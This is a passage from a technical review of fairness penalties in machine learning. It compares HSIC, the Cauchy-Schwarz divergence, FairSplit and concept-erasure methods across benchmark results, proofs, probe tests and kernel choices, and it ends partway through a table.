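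On Adult, HSIC left a gap of 1.9 points at the usual cut-off of 0.5 but 11.2 points at the worst cut-off. The tuned bandwidth was 1 on Adult and 5 on CelebA. If the kernel acts on probabilities, both bandwidths are wide enough to make it nearly linear, so the penalty does little beyond equalising the groups' mean scores. This can't fully explain the larger gap, because DiffMCDP targets the worst cut-off directly and did no better there.

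The networks also trained for only 150 steps, with the fairness penalty active for the last 100. In batches of 128, the 150 steps covered 19,200 photographs, less than a tenth of CelebA. Few photographs appeared more than once, so the networks had little chance to satisfy the penalty by memorising individual records, which is a risk in longer training. The results may therefore not carry over to networks that pass over their data many times.

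### More than two groups

Most of the other penalties compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. HSIC works unchanged with more groups or outcome classes, because one-hot coding handles any number of groups and a kernel can compare vectors of class probabilities. Of the fairness methods in the table, Shkabrii and colleagues could use only HSIC and adversarial debiasing on UTKFace, with three racial groups and three age classes, and COMPAS, with four combinations of sex and age.

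With standard training, the largest gap was 27.9 points on UTKFace and 35.2 on COMPAS. On UTKFace, the better of the two rivals reduced it to less than FairSplit's 12.6 points. On COMPAS, the better of the two reduced the average gap across cut-offs from 17.9 to 6.7 points. The tuned HSIC weight was 50 on CelebA, 70 on Adult, 200 on COMPAS and 300 on UTKFace, a sixfold range, so no single value would serve as a default.

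### When one group is rare

The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ in HSIC suggests that the penalty should be much weaker when one group is small. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this by resampling CelebA so that one sex made up 5% of the training images. They kept the penalty weights they had tuned on the original data, where the split is 58 to 42.

The parity gap was 54.0 points with standard training, 52.3 with adversarial debiasing and 19.4 with HSIC. The HSIC gap was also smaller than the 23.9-point gap in the original data. HSIC's average precision was about the same as FairSplit's 80.7, compared with 84.1 for standard training.

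This contradicts the earlier squared-error formula for the share of the gap that remains. HSIC left 45% of the gap on the original data, which corresponds to a weight of about 5 under that formula. With a 5% group, the same weight should leave 81% of the gap, or about 44 points. The observed remaining gap is less than half of that.

The formula assumes an exact minimum, a linear kernel and squared error, and the experiment is not certain to meet any of these conditions. The mismatch between the formula and the result may come from the networks' optimiser, Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. After 50 steps of ordinary training, the gradient of the prediction loss may be small, and even a weak penalty could then move the network a long way in 100 steps. No experiment has isolated this effect. The calculation still describes the objective's minimum, but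 the result shows that it's a poor guide to a short training run.

The test covers one dataset, CelebA, where a group of 5% is still thousands of photographs. In a dataset the size of COMPAS, 5% would be about 260 people.

### Training time

Shkabrii and colleagues timed each method on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU.

| Method | Adult (seconds) | CelebA (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 11.4 | 27.7 |
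| Prejudice Remover | 11.3 | 29.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 10.6 | 28.6 |
| HSIC on predictions | 11.9 | 28.4 |
| FairMixup | 12.4 | 35.8 |
| DRAlign | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| DiffMCDP | 16.3 | 28.8 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 16.6 | 35.5 |

HSIC added 5% to training time on Adult and 3% on CelebA. Differences of a few per cent are within the noise, since adversarial debiasing was faster than standard training on Adult even though it trains an extra network. Tuning adds more time than the penalty itself, because each candidate weight and bandwidth needs its own set of runs.

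### The case for the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness via Independence* that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is a better fairness penalty than HSIC. They support this with a geometric argument about scale, a proof, plots of the penalties' loss landscapes and benchmarks. The paper is the conference version of their *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*.

If the groups' scores have very different spreads, their mean embeddings have different lengths, and MMD may then be large even when the angle between the embeddings is small (under a Gaussian kernel, it is never exactly zero for two different distributions). Liu and colleagues regard this as an artefact of scale that normalisation removes. But a difference in spread can also be a real disparity, as in the earlier equal-means case, where the spread alone makes the selection rates unequal.

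The divergence is also not immune to the scale of the predictions. If everyone in one group has the same score and everyone in the other has a score $d$ away, then $a=b=1$, $c=e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, and

$$D_{CS} = \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing all scores by 10 divides this value by 100, as with linear HSIC. Scaling the bandwidth with the median distance would prevent this shrinkage, but it would do the same for HSIC.

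The same formula shows an advantage of $D_{CS}$ that Liu and colleagues do not stress. With groups 0.4 apart and a bandwidth of 0.05, the slope of Gaussian HSIC is practically zero, so training can't close the gap. The slope of $D_{CS}$ is $2d/\sigma^2$, or 320, and it grows with the distance. The divergence therefore keeps pulling distant groups together when the kernel is too narrow, but it needs a small weight so that it doesn't outweigh the prediction loss. $D_{CS}$ also has no factor for group size.

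With a wide kernel, $D_{CS}$ and HSIC are almost proportional. At σ = 10, the similarity of any two probabilities lies between 0.995 and 1, where $\ln x$ is very close to $x-1$. $D_{CS}$ then nearly equals the squared MMD whenever the groups' mean scores clearly differ, and with two groups HSIC is the squared MMD times a constant. Liu and colleagues say in the main text that they set the bandwidth by the median heuristic, but in an appendix they give σ = 10 as an example of the bandwidth in the main experiments. If the appendix is right and the kernel acted on probabilities, the two penalties differed in little more than their weights.

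### What the proof covers

Liu and colleagues state that if the scores in each group are normally distributed, $D_{CS}$ between the groups is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure from which mutual information is built, in either direction. Their proof splits $D_{CS}$ minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence into a part that depends on the means and a part that depends on the covariances, and shows that neither part is positive. But the proof starts from an expression that is half of $D_{CS}$ as they define it, so it establishes only that $D_{CS}$ is at most twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They stress that only the comparison requires normal scores, not training.

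With the full definition, the stated inequality can fail. Take two groups with mean scores of 0.3 and 0.7. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $D_{CS}$ are both 8. If the second group's standard deviation is 0.2, $D_{CS}$ is 3.4, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first group from the second is only 2.3. Even a valid inequality between the two divergences would not show that either one controls unfairness better. That would require proving that each divergence bounds the parity gap and comparing the bounds.

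HSIC doesn't appear in the proof. The conclusion of the conference paper extends the claim of a tighter bound to MMD and the gap in means, but this extension rests on the geometric argument about angles. Liu and colleagues do prove, for any distribution, that $D_{CS}$ measures an angle and MMD a distance.

### Loss landscapes

A loss landscape shows how a loss changes as a network's weights move away from their trained values. Liu and colleagues plot the landscapes of three fairness penalties. The innermost contour runs from −2 to 1 for the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence and from −2 to 2 for both HSIC and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They interpret the smaller contour as a sign that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is more robust to changes in the weights.

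The usual interpretation is the opposite, because the loss stays low inside the innermost contour, so a larger region means that the weights can move further before fairness suffers. The size of a contour also depends on the units of the penalty. Multiplying HSIC by 10 moves every contour of a fixed value inwards without changing the trained model. These plots therefore can't rank penalties on different scales, and even if they could, the difference between 3 units and 4 would be slight.

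### The benchmark results of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues compared five penalties over ten random splits of each dataset. They took one task on income and one on travel time from the American Community Survey (ACS). The table gives accuracy and the parity gap in percentage points. Its CelebA and travel-time results come from the earlier version of the paper.

| Data and attribute | Standard: accuracy | Standard: gap | HSIC: accuracy | HSIC: gap | Cauchy-Schwarz: accuracy | Cauchy-Schwarz: gap |
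| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | 85.6 | 16.5 | 82.9 | 2.7 | 83.3 | 2.4 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 | 13.5 | 85.0 | 7.9 | 83.5 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.9 | 13.2 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 64.3 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 1.8 |
| ACS income, sex | 82.0 | 10.3 | 81.4 | 1.5 | 81.9 | 0.8 |
| ACS income, race | 81.2 | 10.1 | 81.4 | 1.0 | 80.8 | 0.8 |
| ACS travel time, sex | 66.2 | 8.3 | 66.0 | 1.0 | 65.7 | 0.2 |
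| ACS travel time, race | 66.4 | 9.3 | 65.8 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| CelebA, sex | 78.1 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| CelebA, age | 78.1 | 41.7 | 66.0 | 2.0 | 65.3 | 1.3 |

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smaller gap in all ten rows, but HSIC was more accurate in five of them, so neither method was better on both measures in those rows. The clearest example is Adult with race as the attribute, where HSIC had higher accuracy than standard training and a gap of 7.9 points, which suggests that its weight was too low to have much effect. In the other five rows, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty was better on both measures, often by a small margin. On Adult with sex as the attribute, the gaps differ by 0.24 points, which is less than either standard deviation (0.54 and 0.85).

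The trade-off curves, which compare the methods at equal accuracy, provide stronger support for the divergence. On Adult, COMPAS and ACS income, it had the lowest parity gap at most levels of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also report an equal opportunity gap on Adult of 2.3 points for the divergence and 18.5 for HSIC.

Their text and tables don't always agree. In the text, the MMD penalty's parity gap on one task is above 14 points, worse than the 13.2 for standard training. In the table, the gap on COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute is also 13.2 for standard training, but 3.1 for MMD.

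### Whether the tuning was equal

Liu and colleagues tried 15 weights for HSIC, from 0.1 to 1,000, and 15 for their own Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, from 0.000001 to 150. They tried 11 for the direct gap penalty and eight for Prejudice Remover. Their search for HSIC was therefore about as wide as for their own penalty, and it included the range of 50 to 300 where the tuned weights of Shkabrii and colleagues lie.

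The comparison was less equal in other respects. The Cauchy-Schwarz objective also penalizes the size of the network's weights, and the strength of this penalty was tuned from 0.001 to 10. This setting affects fairness by itself. In the sensitivity test on Adult, with the Cauchy-Schwarz term at its smallest weight, raising the strength of the weight-size penalty from 0.001 to 10 lowered the parity gap from 7.2 to 4.2 points. The paper describes no such term for the other fairness penalties.

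They chose settings by cross-validation but state no rule for weighing accuracy against the gap. This matters on CelebA, where all five penalised models lost between 11 and 16 points of accuracy and HSIC's AUC fell from 86.6 to 69.3. Shkabrii and colleagues' rule would almost certainly have excluded such models. HSIC's gap on CelebA is 2.2 points in one paper and 23.9 in the other, mainly because the researchers chose different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

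Liu and colleagues also compared four penalties on Adult across the four combinations of sex and race. The comparison was clearly unequal because they gave every penalty a weight of 0.5, and a shared weight has no meaning for penalties in different units. Shkabrii and colleagues' tuned weight for HSIC on Adult was 70, which is 140 times larger, though conventions differ between implementations. The largest gap between the four groups was 24.1 points with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and 26.2 with HSIC, so neither had much effect.

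The comparison by Shkabrii and colleagues is better controlled because it uses one selection rule for every method and searches over both weight and bandwidth for HSIC. But FairSplit has four loss weights to tune, compared with two settings for HSIC, which gives it more chances to do well under that rule.

### Whether the papers rank HSIC alike

Two benchmarks disagree on how HSIC compares with other fairness penalties. On Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, Shkabrii and colleagues found a smaller gap for HSIC (1.9 points) than for Prejudice Remover (3.6) or their MMD method (3.7). Liu and colleagues found the largest gap for HSIC (2.7), compared with 2.5 for MMD and 0.7 for Prejudice Remover. On CelebA, HSIC did better than Prejudice Remover in both papers, but their results for MMD conflict.

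The two papers disagree on whether Prejudice Remover or HSIC leaves the smaller fairness gap on Adult, but in both, the method with the smaller gap also predicted less well. Prejudice Remover was 1.1 points less accurate than HSIC in Liu and colleagues' test, and HSIC's average precision was 1.5 points lower than Prejudice Remover's in the other paper. These results are consistent with the two penalties offering similar trade-offs between fairness and performance, with each paper comparing them at a different point. The papers use different MMD algorithms, so the ranks of their MMD methods need not match.

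Han and colleagues found in 2023 that HSIC was weak on images, but this also depends on the comparison. In the 2026 test, HSIC had the second-smallest gap of the seven existing methods on CelebA. In Liu and colleagues' results, it ranked fourth of five on CelebA with sex as the attribute and second of five on both COMPAS tasks.

Two of the three papers propose a new method, and each finds that its own method performs best. Han and colleagues proposed none, so their favourable result for HSIC is the least exposed to bias towards a new method, but it predates the methods that now compete with HSIC. Across the three papers, HSIC is a strong baseline that takes little compute and reliably narrows parity gaps. The evidence that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence improves on it comes from one research group and is strongest when the curves are compared at equal accuracy.

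### Public benchmarks and systems in use

All three groups of researchers ran their tests on public datasets, not on systems that make decisions about people. They drew their test records at random from the same data as their training records. A lender's applicants change with the economy and the lender's marketing, so a penalty that equalised selection rates on last year's applicants may not do so on this year's.

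The benchmarks also fix the cut-off at 0.5, but an employer with 20 vacancies would set it at the twentieth-highest score. On Adult, changing the cut-off alone can widen HSIC's gap from 1.9 points to as much as 11.2. Their training data also records the sensitive attribute for everyone, but many organisations don't collect it.

Measuring accuracy against recorded labels is also a problem, because the labels may carry the bias that the penalty is meant to remove. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and report several accuracy measures in response, but all of them use the same labels. Benchmark records are fixed before any model makes a decision, so in lending they can't show whether the additional applicants accepted by a penalised model repay their loans. A lender using such a model could show this by publishing selection rates by group, the cut-off in force and the later outcomes of the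 people it accepted.

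## Penalising the internal representation instead of the prediction

A network's internal representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers (512 for a photograph, say). The layers that compute it form the encoder, and the final layer, the head, turns it into a prediction. A penalty on predictions constrains only the head's output, so the embedding can still differ by group.

Suppose the embedding has two features, women and men are equally numerous, and the average embedding is (0, 0) for women and (1, 1) for men. A head that subtracts the second feature from the first gives both sexes the same average output, so linear HSIC on the predictions is zero. Linear HSIC on the embedding, with one-hot coding of sex, is 0.25. If someone later trains a new head on the same embedding and it uses only the first feature, the average outputs for the two sexes differ by 1. Embeddings are often reused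 this way because training a head takes much less compute than training an encoder.

Real networks behave similarly. The HSIC penalty on predictions cut the parity gap on Adult to 1.9 points, but Shkabrii and colleagues could still predict sex from the embedding using a linear probe, with a balanced accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 71.7% after standard training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of each group that the probe identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50% with two groups.

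### How FairSplit divides the embedding

The FairSplit method uses a binary mask $b$ to sort the features of the embedding into two sets. Features marked 1 form the Fair Space, $z_f$, which is the head's only input. Features marked 0 form the Sensitive Space, $z_s$, which can hold information about the sensitive attribute without that information reaching the prediction.

Four terms join the usual prediction loss. Two of them use HSIC with opposite signs:

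$$\rho_f\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_f,s)-\rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_s,s).$$

Training therefore weakens the dependence on the attribute in the Fair Space and strengthens it in the Sensitive Space. The reward for dependence can't grow without limit, because this normalised HSIC is always below the number of groups minus one. The other two terms are compression losses, which pull people with the same label together in the Fair Space and people from the same group together in the Sensitive Space.

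Gradient descent can't learn a mask of zeros and ones, so training alternates between the network and the mask. For each feature, let $V_y$ be the sum of squared deviations from the class averages and $V_s$ the sum of squared deviations from the group averages. If the mask value could be any number between 0 and 1, the best choice would minimise $b^2V_y+(1-b)^2V_s$, which gives

$$b^*=\frac{V_s}{V_y+V_s}.$$

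The procedure smooths this value over batches and rounds it to 0 or 1. A feature therefore stays in the Fair Space when $V_y$ is smaller than $V_s$, that is, when the label explains more of the feature's variation than the group does.

The mask only compares how much of a feature's variation the label and sex each explain. If the label explains 30% and sex explains 20%, then $b^*$ is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53, and the feature stays in the Fair Space despite its link with sex. The HSIC term has to remove the dependence on sex that remains.

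### A bound for linear heads

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound for any linear head that reads the Fair Space. Let $K$ be the number of outputs, $d_f$ the number of features in the Fair Space and $B$ the largest absolute weight in the head. The largest gap between two groups' mean outputs is at most

$$c_G\,B\sqrt{K d_f}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(z_f,s)},$$

where HSIC has linear kernels and $c_G$ is the constant from their lemma on mean outputs. If $\mathbf W$ is the head's weight matrix and $\mathbf C$ the cross-covariance between the Fair Space and the groups, the covariance between the outputs and the groups is $\mathbf{WC}$. Its norm is at most the norm of $\mathbf W$ times the norm of $\mathbf C$. The norm of $\mathbf C$ is $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$, and the norm of $\mathbf W$ is at most $B\sqrt{Kd_f}$, because it has $Kd_f$ weights and none exceeds $B$.

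In the two-feature example, $c_G$ is 2.83 and the bound for a single output with weights of at most 1 is $2.83\times\sqrt2\times0.5=2$. A head that adds the two features has a gap of exactly 2, while a head that subtracts them has the same bound but no gap. Because the bound covers the worst head with weights of that size, it is loose for most heads, but it also applies to heads that have not been trained yet.

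On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the true gap in mean outputs on Adult, 2.4 times on CelebA, 5.5 times on UTKFace and 14.3 times on COMPAS. Adult and CelebA have two groups, so the constant $c_G$ adds no slack and all of the excess comes from how the bound treats the head's weights. On COMPAS, $c_G$ is also large because the smallest group is rare.

The theorem also requires the linear version of HSIC, while training minimises a normalised version with a Gaussian kernel. Both are zero when the Fair Space is independent of the attribute, but a small value of one doesn't guarantee a particular value of the other. Like the lemma, the theorem limits differences in mean outputs rather than in selection rates.

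The factor $\sqrt{d_f}$ suggests that a smaller Fair Space should be fairer. When Shkabrii and colleagues raised $\rho_s$ on CelebA, the Fair Space shrank and the gaps generally narrowed. But size alone has little effect. Standard training on Adult left a gap of 19.8 points with a 32-feature embedding and 17.5 points with a 512-feature one.

### What each part contributes

Shkabrii and colleagues added the components one at a time to separate their effects. The gaps below are demographic parity gaps in percentage points. F1, which combines precision and recall, is the score for the three age classes of UTKFace.

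| Version | CelebA: gap | CelebA: average precision | UTKFace: gap | UTKFace: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 27.9 | 73.8 |
| HSIC on the whole embedding | 26.6 | 80.7 | 17.8 | 71.8 |
| Mask added, no losses on the Sensitive Space | 22.2 | 80.1 | 15.3 | 71.1 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 | 12.6 | 70.4 |
| FairSplit without HSIC on the Fair Space | 51.7 | 82.9 | 33.4 | 73.8 |

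The ordinary HSIC penalty accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction on CelebA and two thirds on UTKFace. The mask and the losses on the Sensitive Space each account for about half of the rest. On CelebA, these last two steps barely lower average precision, so they improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On UTKFace, F1 fell slightly at each step, but by less than the variation between runs.

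Without the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space, the gap on UTKFace was larger than under standard training. On CelebA, the Fair Space shrank to 25 features on average but the gap stayed at 51.7 points, so a small Fair Space evidently does not prevent a large gap without the penalty. However, one of the five CelebA networks had collapsed to a constant prediction.

Moving the penalty from the predictions to the embedding did not improve the results by itself. On CelebA, HSIC on the whole embedding left a gap of 26.6 points, while HSIC on the predictions left a gap of 23.9 points with slightly higher average precision. Penalising the embedding is harder because the penalty has to suppress every difference between the sexes in 512 features, including differences that the head would not use.

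FairSplit needs the sensitive attribute during training. On CelebA, the gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points when 30% of the sex labels were missing, and the benefit disappeared when 30% were wrong.

### Reusing the Fair Space for another task

The case for penalising the embedding depends on whether the gains persist when the head is replaced. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this with three frozen pretrained image models (two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2). They trained a small network with 256 output features on top of each model to predict whether a person in CelebA has high cheekbones, and used FairSplit to divide those features. They then fixed the Fair Space and trained a new linear head on it, without sex labels, to predict whether the person is young.

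| Pretrained model | Gap, standard | Gap, FairSplit | Average precision, standard | Average precision, FairSplit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 95.2 | 90.9 |

The gap for the new task fell by about half or more on all three models. The settings were chosen on the first model and reused on the other two, so the result doesn't depend on tuning for each model. This is expected from the theorem, since low covariance with sex in the Fair Space limits every linear head. But the test covers only one pair of tasks on the same celebrity photographs, and the new head was always linear.

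Shkabrii and colleagues also trained FairSplit from the start with a non-linear head, which the theorem doesn't cover. The gap fell from 53.7 to 23.1 points on CelebA and from 30.4 to 17.5 on UTKFace. The remaining gaps are about 5 points wider than with a linear head. A non-linear head can use information about the attribute that a linear one can't.

### What probes can still read

Probes measure that information directly. Shkabrii and colleagues trained two kinds on the input features of each method's head: a linear probe (logistic regression) and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy in per cent.

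| Method | Adult: linear | Adult: non-linear | UTKFace: linear | UTKFace: non-linear | COMPAS: linear | COMPAS: non-linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Standard training | 71.7 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.0 | 80.1 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| HSIC on predictions | 72.0 | 78.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
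| FairSplit | 60.5 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 25.3 | 35.2 |

FairSplit made the sensitive attribute much harder for a linear probe to predict, and on COMPAS the linear probe did no better than guessing. On Adult, however, a non-linear probe predicted sex from the Fair Space almost as well as from an ordinary network. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the parity gap on Adult but made sex easier for a linear probe to predict. This may be because a network can use sex to offset proxies for it, as the regression models did when they had sex as an input.

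The gap between linear and neural probes is wider on the CLIP features. Linear probes scored 50% to 64%, but neural probes reached 95.9% when the task was smiling, 89.0% for youth, 97.2% for high cheekbones and 94.8% for wavy hair. So the Fair Space is far from independent of sex, even though its penalty uses a characteristic kernel.

Such a kernel guarantees independence only when the population HSIC is exactly zero, and training stops well short of that. The bandwidth, which was σ = 5 for these models, probably matters too. Because the kernel also divides the squared distance by the number of features, two people have a typical similarity of about 0.96 if each feature has a variance of 1. The kernel is nearly linear at that width, so the penalty would act mostly on differences in means. Normalisation can amplify the weaker non-linear part, but its constant ε limits how much.

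A linear probe can still recover a protected attribute after the parity gap has shrunk. In the CelebA model that predicts "attractive", the parity gap fell from 52.8 to 18.3 points, yet a linear probe read sex from the Fair Space with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% from the whole embedding of the standard network. The scale of the features may explain this. If a feature is 0 for every woman and 0.01 for every man, a head with weights of at most 1 can turn it into a gap of at most 0.01 in mean outputs, but a probe that can multiply it by 1,000 can identify everyone's sex.

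The probes therefore don't contradict the parity results, but they rule out a stronger reading of them. Someone who publishes a Fair Space can expect smaller gaps from ordinary linear heads, but can't promise that the features conceal anyone's sex or that a flexible model trained on them will be fair. Shkabrii and colleagues describe their method as reducing linear dependence rather than removing the attribute. They also advise protecting the model's parameters where the attribute must stay private, since the Sensitive Space retains it by design.

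### HSIC for CLIP's text and image features

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) had already applied a form of HSIC to CLIP. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the short description whose feature vector is closest to the photograph's. Both the text and image features can carry bias, so FairerCLIP transforms both. Its objective rewards the new features' dependence on the target label and penalises their dependence on the sensitive attribute. It also rewards dependence between the new text and image features, which keeps them comparable.

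Their dependence measure is

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S)=\sum_j\sum_\beta \mathrm{Cov}\big(Z_j,\beta(S)\big)^2,$$

where $Z_j$ is the $j$-th new feature and the functions β form a basis of the attribute's kernel space. Dehdashtian and colleagues state that a value of zero implies independence. That is wrong in general, because the measure is HSIC with a linear kernel on $Z$, which is zero in the equal-means case. The transformation from CLIP's features to $Z$ is non-linear, but that doesn't make the measure sensitive to anything beyond the means of $Z$.

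As in regression, the linear kernel has a practical benefit. When either the text or the image transformation is fixed, solving an eigenvalue problem gives the best choice of the other exactly, so the procedure alternates between the two. Dehdashtian and colleagues report training 4 to 10 times faster than with existing methods. Equal means also suit this use fairly well, because CLIP's comparison is close to a linear function of the image features.

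FairerCLIP can also work without labels by using CLIP's own predictions instead. It updates the predicted target labels after each round but keeps its initial predictions of sex, because the transformed features become worse at predicting sex.

### Erasing an attribute from non-linear probes

Concept erasure is a related field with the stricter aim of editing a pretrained model's embeddings so that no classifier can recover an attribute. LEACE achieves this for linear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why mapping the data into a kernel's feature space and erasing linearly there isn't enough to extend this result to all classifiers.

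In the equal-means case with the features $(z,z^2)$, everyone in the first group has the vector (0.5, 0.25), while the second group splits between (0.1, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.81). Subtracting each group's average leaves (0, 0) for the first group and (−0.4, −0.4) or (0.4, 0.4) for the second. Every linear function of these vectors now has the same average in both groups, but squaring the first entry still identifies the group. Grünewälder and Khaleghi, who clean features with the same kind of subtraction, prove that independence would follow if the cleaned vectors were still the feature vectors of actual inputs under a characteristic kernel. In general they are not, and their distance from such vectors bounds the remaining dependence.

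Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, applies the kernel to the edited representation. It trains a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping a high HSIC with the original embedding and, if available, the task labels. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that align with the useful information and have no covariance with the attribute. These functions become the input to the next encoder, and the cycle repeats.

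They tested Obliviator on language model embeddings. One dataset, Bias in Bios, contains short biographies labelled by profession and gender, and two others contain tweets labelled by race, inferred from dialect. On embeddings from BERT, an early language model, Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to nearly that of always guessing the more common group. With the best rival method, probe accuracy stayed 8 to 14 points above that level, depending on the dataset and on whether the researchers had fine-tuned BERT for the task.

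Repeating the encoder training proved important. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with the same HSIC loss, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete. An encoder with four hidden layers instead of one did no better. The last stage of erasure was also the slowest. On BERT embeddings without task labels, full erasure took 483 seconds, including 324 to lower gender accuracy from 60% to chance. FairSplit trains its encoder only once, for 150 to 600 steps, so it is not surprising that probes found sex information in its Fair Space.

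Their experiments also show that a weak probe can miss information that a representation contains. On the output of the single four-layer encoder, neural probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% accuracy. The neural probes matched it after a step that reduced the number of features, so the information had already been there and they had just been hard to train. Akbari and colleagues now report the highest accuracy among ten probes. By that standard, the two kinds of probe in the FairSplit tests give only a lower limit on what the Fair Space reveals.

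Erasing the attribute lowers task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are related. In tweets where race and sentiment were unrelated, reducing the accuracy of race prediction to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one racial group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), instead looks for a projection of the embeddings that makes the MMD between groups small. With two groups, HSIC is a constant multiple of the squared MMD, so the two methods differ more in how they change the embeddings than in the criterion. The argument for a projection is that it discards information. Other non-linear methods learn functions that become nearly non-invertible during training but remain invertible, so they remove no information.

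*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses HSIC only to remove the attribute and relies on reconstruction to preserve everything else. An encoder maps the embedding $x$ to $z$, and a decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$ and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, $z$ does not need to contain it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC term between $z$ and the attribute.

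When gender accuracy on BERT embeddings was about 56%, close to the 54% share of men in the data, this method kept a profession accuracy of about 74%, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. On LLaMA embeddings, this method's profession accuracy was about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator, but a probe could still identify gender 63% of the time.

With a fixed bandwidth, shrinking the features lowers Gaussian HSIC. This matters more for erasure, because anyone can undo the shrinking and recover the attribute. In their simulation, Simai and colleagues reset the bandwidth to the median distance in every batch, so shrinking the features no longer lowers the penalty. Akbari and colleagues normalise each person's feature vector instead.

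Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is exactly independent of the attribute, then $z$ holds as much information about $x$ as any independent representation can. The proof assumes that the information worth keeping is unrelated to the attribute. In a simulation that violated this assumption to increasing degrees, non-linear probes never predicted the attribute better than chance, and the method lost only the part of the data tied to the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite samples isn't guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction and exact independence.

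## Experiments that vary the kernel and bandwidth

Calculations show that a Gaussian kernel that is wide compared with the data acts almost like a linear one, and that plain HSIC shrinks as its kernel widens. Few experiments test this directly. Shkabrii and colleagues ran the most complete one, retraining FairSplit on CelebA with different kernels on the embedding and every other setting unchanged. In the table, gaps are in percentage points and ± values are standard deviations across five seeds.

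| Kernel | Bandwidth σ | Parity gap | Average gap over cut-offs | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard training) | – | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 35.9 | 84.5 |
| Gaussian | 2 | 24.7 ± 2.4 | 13.5 | 80.8 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 19.9 ± 1.9 | 10.6 | 80.7 |
| Gaussian | 4 | 19.9 ± 1.0 | 10.4 | 81.0 |
| Gaussian | 5 | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 9.4 | 80.4 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 20.8 ± 1.6 | 9.8 | 79.3 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 5 | 18.6 ± 2.9 | 10.0 | 80.5 |
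| Laplacian | 5 | 35.4 ± 6.6 | 16.4 | 78.1 |

For two people a distance $r$ apart, the Laplacian kernel is $e^{-r/\sigma}$ and the Matérn 3/2 kernel is $(1+\sqrt3\,r/\sigma)\,e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\sigma}$. Both are characteristic, like the Gaussian kernel.

Shkabrii and colleagues write in their main text that the results "remain stable for different kernel types and for different kernel bandwidths", but the Laplacian kernel left almost twice the gap of the Gaussian kernel, a difference of more than five times its standard error. The Laplacian kernel also lowered average precision more, to 78.1, which is below the 95% minimum of about 80.3 that they required in their other comparisons. Elsewhere they limit the claim to smooth kernels, which the table supports, although it includes only two smooth kernels.

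The bandwidths cover only part of the range that matters. If each feature has a variance of 1, two people have a typical similarity of 0.78 at σ = 2 and 0.99 at σ = 10, so every kernel in the sweep is fairly wide. The median heuristic, as Garreau and colleagues define it, would give σ = 1, which is narrower than any of them. The narrowest of the five kernels had the largest gap, so the results don't show that even narrower ones would work well.

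### Why the Laplacian kernel behaves differently

At small distances, the Gaussian and Matérn kernels fall with the square of the distance, and this squared term responds only to differences in means. The Laplacian kernel falls in proportion to the distance itself, so at very large bandwidths it approaches the distance kernel used in distance covariance, which detects every kind of difference between groups.

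The earlier two-group cases show how much this matters. In the equal-means case, one group scores 0.5 and the other group's scores are split between 0.1 and 0.9. In the separated case, the groups score 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives HSIC in the equal-means case as a fraction of its value in the separated case.

| Kernel | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
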